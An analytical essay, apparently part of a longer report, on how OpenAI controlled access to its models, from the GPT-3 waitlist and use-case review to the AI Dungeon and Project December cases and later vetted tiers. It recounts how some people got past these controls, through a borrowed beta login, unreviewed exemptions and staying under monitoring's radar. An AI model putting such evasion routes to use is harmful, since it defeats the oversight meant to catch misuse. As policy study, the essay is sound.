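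OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, on 16 April, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). On 30 October, it released the more advanced GPT-6 Rosalind to organisations it had approved for its Research tier.

Under this scheme, OpenAI also vets both the user and the use, and looks particularly at the organisation. During the original preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form required a government ID check and asked for legitimate research with a clear public benefit. Organisations also needed good security, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a lower tier, Discovery, which provides an older model under stricter monitoring. Neither tier allows customer-facing products.

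In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, its new general-purpose model, to a small group of customers at the US government's request. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, put the number at about 20. The Information reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Publicly, OpenAI said only, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had told the government which partners were participating.

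According to these accounts, the preview involved vetting users, but there is no sign that anyone reviewed each customer's applications. It was therefore closer to the GPT-3 waitlist than to the use-case review. It was also much shorter, lasting less than two weeks before OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

The preview took some of the power over access away from the developer, as critics of structured access had wanted. But a government that approves customers during private talks is not the neutral body with known standards that Shevlane had in mind. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On the day of the general release, Altman said that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", as Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

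Under its November 2026 policies, OpenAI vets both the customer and the use when it approves national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. Its principles allow it to refuse a particular use even when the partner is eligible. OpenAI expects its decisions to form a body of "case law", which it promises to share within the company. GPT-3 developers had also wanted to see past decisions, so that they could judge their own chances of approval.

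OpenAI says in the same principles that it is "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI". But it still decides which government uses of its own models to support, much as it once decided which GPT-3 applications could launch.

When a company wants to resell direct access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI vets the company and its proposed arrangement, but not everything the company's customers later do. This vetting addresses the weakness that AI Dungeon had exposed in the GPT-3 waitlist.

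## How well did review and staged access work?

In March 2022, four months after it ended the waitlist, OpenAI reported that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, and that it believed its controls had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off approach. This was the company's own assessment, and it did not publish the underlying counts. Outsiders could not tell how many incidents there had been, how serious they were or how long they had lasted. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on incidents that year.

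If "hundreds" is accurate, it is good evidence for monitoring and for keeping the weights private. OpenAI noticed these people and stopped them, which it could not have done to someone running a downloaded copy of GPT-2. It is weaker evidence for the waitlist and the use-case review, because everyone in the count had already reached GPT-3, either directly or through somebody's application. OpenAI did not say how many had used applications its reviewers had approved, and the count leaves out anyone it failed to catch.

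OpenAI designed its rules and detection mainly around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content, but it also found people using GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products and role-play racist fantasies. These surprises support the case for an API, since a company that can't foresee every misuse needs to be able to respond later. They are less encouraging for review before launch, which depends on predicting misuse.

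OpenAI admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse when it had no clear policy on the subject. Steven Adler joined in December 2020 to manage product safety. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview by The Cognitive Revolution, he said that when he arrived, OpenAI had rules about which applications it allowed but no policy on content, and that its content filter was "really, really inaccurate".

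In its retrospective, OpenAI said that after limiting the length of GPT-3's outputs, it ran a pilot study of longer text and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. This is a good reason to doubt a restriction that many developers had to design around. But OpenAI gave no figures, and the pilot involved a small number of customers, who may have been more trustworthy than most. The overall rate of rule violations is also a poor measure of influence operations, the danger that the limits were meant to reduce.

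At least one deception went unnoticed. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes how Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write self-help blog posts in the summer of 2020. Porr had no access of his own, so a PhD student ran his prompts for him. He published about one post a day for two weeks without saying that a machine had written them, then stopped by choice. One post reached the top of the forum Hacker News. The problem was that readers thought a person had written the posts, and Porr pointed out that nothing in the text itself would have looked like misuse to OpenAI.

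### What does a high approval rate mean?

In March 2023, an OpenAI spokesperson explained to TechCrunch why the company no longer needed pre-launch review, saying that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process". This suggests that review had caught very little, but it could also mean that review had discouraged bad applications or led developers to improve them before approval.

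The approval rate doesn't measure how many developers the rules and review affected, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 developers have ideas for applications, and 30 give up after reading the guidelines. Of the 70 who apply, 40 pass immediately, 25 pass after making changes the reviewers requested, and 5 fail. OpenAI has approved 93 per cent of the applications, but its rules and reviewers have changed the outcome for 60 of the 100 developers. If all 100 had applied and 93 had passed without making changes, the approval rate would have been the same, but review would have changed the outcome for only 7.

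To choose between these readings, we would need to know:

- how many developers abandoned an idea because of the guidelines, or withdrew an application
- how many approvals came only after changes, and what those changes were
- how often approved applications later broke the rules, compared with similar applications that nobody had reviewed

The last comparison would matter most, because changing an application does not necessarily make it safer. Applications launched after October 2022, when developers no longer had to wait for approval, might make that comparison possible. But OpenAI also relaxed some of its rules and improved its monitoring around that time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading.

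There is some evidence that review did more than refuse applications. According to Shevlane, OpenAI's staff might ask a developer to make changes, such as requiring users to log in. They could also obtain test accounts and try to misuse an application. Some developers dropped or redesigned products because of the rules. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often this happened, so the approval rate doesn't show whether review worked.

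### AI Dungeon

The best-known failure of OpenAI's controls involved AI Dungeon, the text adventure game that had given outsiders an early way to try GPT-3. The Utah startup Latitude launched the game on GPT-2 in December 2019 and added GPT-3 in July 2020. Players typed what their characters did, and the model continued the story.

Latitude tried to keep people from using the game as a free route to the API by having GPT-2 write the first response to any custom prompt, its co-founder Nick Walton explained on Twitter (nickwalton00, 2020). But WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI exempted Latitude from the filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content that it required of most customers. Players had noticed in the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and had complained online. OpenAI could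 therefore have known about the danger before it supplied a more capable model.

OpenAI said that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players were prompting the game to produce sexual stories about children. It told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it approached OpenAI on its own initiative. Both accounts could be true, since monitoring might have shown OpenAI how many more such stories players had kept private. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had been "ahead of the curve" in monitoring political content but was "somewhat surprised" by this case.

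Adler recalled the crisis in a 2025 essay for the New York Times, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He did not name the game, but his description fits AI Dungeon. He wrote that in one analysis more than 30 per cent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". This is probably the analysis that WIRED reported in 2021. A player had used a security flaw to download adventures from four days in April, and found that 31 per cent of a sample of 188,000 contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. That figure includes stories about consenting adults, which Latitude allowed, and does not show how many stories involved children.

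There is no record that AI Dungeon ever passed review. The game was using GPT-3 by July 2020, and OpenAI first publicly mentioned a safety review that August. In March 2021 OpenAI said that it reviewed all applications, which would include AI Dungeon if taken literally, but it may have meant only new launches. OpenAI knew what the game was, because it used AI Dungeon in its marketing. Most likely, OpenAI let an early partner in before it had a standard procedure. The case is therefore better evidence against making exceptions than against the review that later developers faced.

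OpenAI learned the scale of the problem through monitoring, and Latitude acted because OpenAI could withdraw its access. Latitude recalled that it could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex and fantasy violence between adults. "The risk of getting shut down was real", it wrote. It began testing a filter on 26 April without telling players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. The filter flagged innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and the game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6.

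Latitude also banned some players by mistake. Members of the game's community then found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the model, and Latitude later found some in OpenAI's original model too. Some players had therefore lost their accounts over text the AI had written. In August 2021, Latitude stopped having staff read players' stories. That month it also agreed on a new approach with OpenAI that would produce fewer false alarms, as Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) records.

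The affair influenced OpenAI's rules for everyone else. Adler wrote that OpenAI banned erotic uses after months of debate, because it lacked the tools to manage them safely. The ban on adult content appeared in OpenAI's published rules that November.

### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer in California, never had permission to use GPT-3. *The Jessica Simulation*, Jason Fagone's 2021 article in the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that one of Rohrer's Twitter followers sent him a log-in for the private beta. In the summer of 2020 he used it to open Project December, a website where anyone could pay $5 to talk to chatbots or design their own. His best-known chatbot was a friendly companion called Samantha. That September Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used the site to simulate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, and talked to the simulation for ten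 hours.

Fagone's article appeared in July 2021 and brought the site a rush of visitors. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). Within days of the article, OpenAI told him it was worried that people could make the chatbots racist or overtly sexual. It demanded changes, including an automated monitoring tool.

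Rohrer refused. In an interview with CodeNewbie shortly before he lost access, he said OpenAI wanted him to record all conversations and flag some of them, which he considered a gross violation of privacy. OpenAI had also raised the possibility that a chatbot might encourage a suicidal user or tell someone how to vote. On 1 September he said on Twitter that OpenAI had emailed him Samantha's "death sentence". The chatbot ran on weaker models for a while before he shut it down.

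Review had no effect on Rohrer's site because he never submitted it for approval. Monitoring does not seem to have had much effect either. The site ran for about a year, and Rohrer said he had managed it by "flying under OpenAI's radar". OpenAI seems to have noticed the site because of publicity and his own request for more capacity. If he had reached the limit of a token quota, then the quota forced him to contact the company, which the review requirement had not done.

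OpenAI ended the site's use of GPT-3 by withdrawing access. On 11 September, Rohrer claimed that OpenAI was also searching everyone's prompts for "Samantha" and closing any matching accounts (Gadgets 360, 2021), but his claim is the only evidence for this. If he was right, OpenAI was using monitoring to stop the chatbot from returning through someone else's log-in, which was how it had first reached GPT-3.

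### Were the costs to developers justified?

OpenAI could change the rules after developers had started building, and the game developer in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* complained about this. Latitude had the same problem with a product that was already popular. It agreed that OpenAI should forbid sexual content about children, but blamed its poor filter on the short deadline.

Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because a company can't respond to unexpected misuse if it promises never to change its rules. But OpenAI could have reduced it by settling its content policy sooner and by not exempting a large customer from its filters. Shevlane notes that OpenAI had an incentive against banning uses it had already permitted, because bans would disrupt its customers.

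Each rule change was riskier for a business that relied on one supplier. In 2021 OpenAI was Latitude's only provider of language models. Latitude later changed its main provider and redesigned its systems so they no longer depended on any single one. This protects the business but also makes it easier for a developer to avoid a supplier's safety rules.

The restrictions on chatbots are harder to judge. Rohrer told The Register, a technology news site, that the idea of these chatbots being dangerous "seems laughable". Later events make OpenAI's concern look more reasonable. In his 2025 essay, Adler described the suicides of three people, including a 14-year-old, who had talked to newer chatbots. One man died after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona he called his "beloved", which suggests that withdrawing a chatbot can also be dangerous.

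These cases don't prove that the chatbots caused the deaths, or that OpenAI was right to restrict almost all social chatbots in 2021. Barbeau knew he was talking to a simulation, and Rohrer thought adults should be free to make that choice. But OpenAI couldn't reliably tell a user like Barbeau from someone in danger, and Rohrer would not accept the monitoring that might have helped. OpenAI therefore had good reason to refuse Rohrer, though its rules also prevented some harmless uses.

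### What could the controls achieve once rivals had similar models?

OpenAI could control only its own models. An employee told Shevlane that the cost of the computing needed to copy GPT-3 gave the company a lead of "a year, at best". Another employee worried that a freely available equivalent would undermine OpenAI's requirements, such as human checks, especially among less scrupulous users.

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied how long OpenAI's lead lasted. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication in May 2020, but kept it private. No one released the weights of an equally good model until Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3's publication, and researchers needed approval to download them. The main obstacle to building such a model was computing power, followed by expertise.

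| Model | Developer | Released | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) | EleutherAI | By April 2021 | Anyone could download it |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | EleutherAI | Summer 2021 | Anyone could download it |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | Customers, through an API |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (20 billion) | EleutherAI | February 2022 | Anyone could download it |
| OPT-175B (175 billion) | Meta | May 2022 | Approved researchers could download it |
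| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | Anyone could download it |

OpenAI's controls were most effective against uses that needed the best model available, because for some purposes a much weaker model was good enough. After Latitude introduced its filter, a new company called NovelAI promised players similar stories using GPT-Neo. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's chat server grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the product had reached early testing. Rohrer had already connected Project December to GPT-J, but he still closed Samantha after losing GPT-3.

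By mid-2022 even that advantage was shrinking. Rethink Priorities estimated that someone could generate 150 million words with BLOOM for about $240 in computing costs, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. Setting up BLOOM would take a very able computer science graduate roughly three months. That work would have deterred a casual spammer, but not a well-funded propaganda operation.

A developer whom OpenAI refused could not easily get the same service elsewhere as long as the main suppliers had similar rules. AI21 Labs and the Canadian company Cohere sold access to their models under guidelines very similar to OpenAI's. Shevlane found that AI21's terms of use linked AI21's name to OpenAI's charter, apparently by mistake.

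Other developers' decisions could also influence OpenAI's. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that when another developer allowed a use without a particular safeguard, OpenAI gave that real weight in deciding whether to allow it too. A ban prevents less harm if customers can go to a competitor. But if every company reasons this way, Adler warned, they may keep undercutting one another's safeguards. In October 2022, five months after Meta released OPT-175B, OpenAI stopped requiring approval before launch. Competition may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI credited better monitoring, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more.
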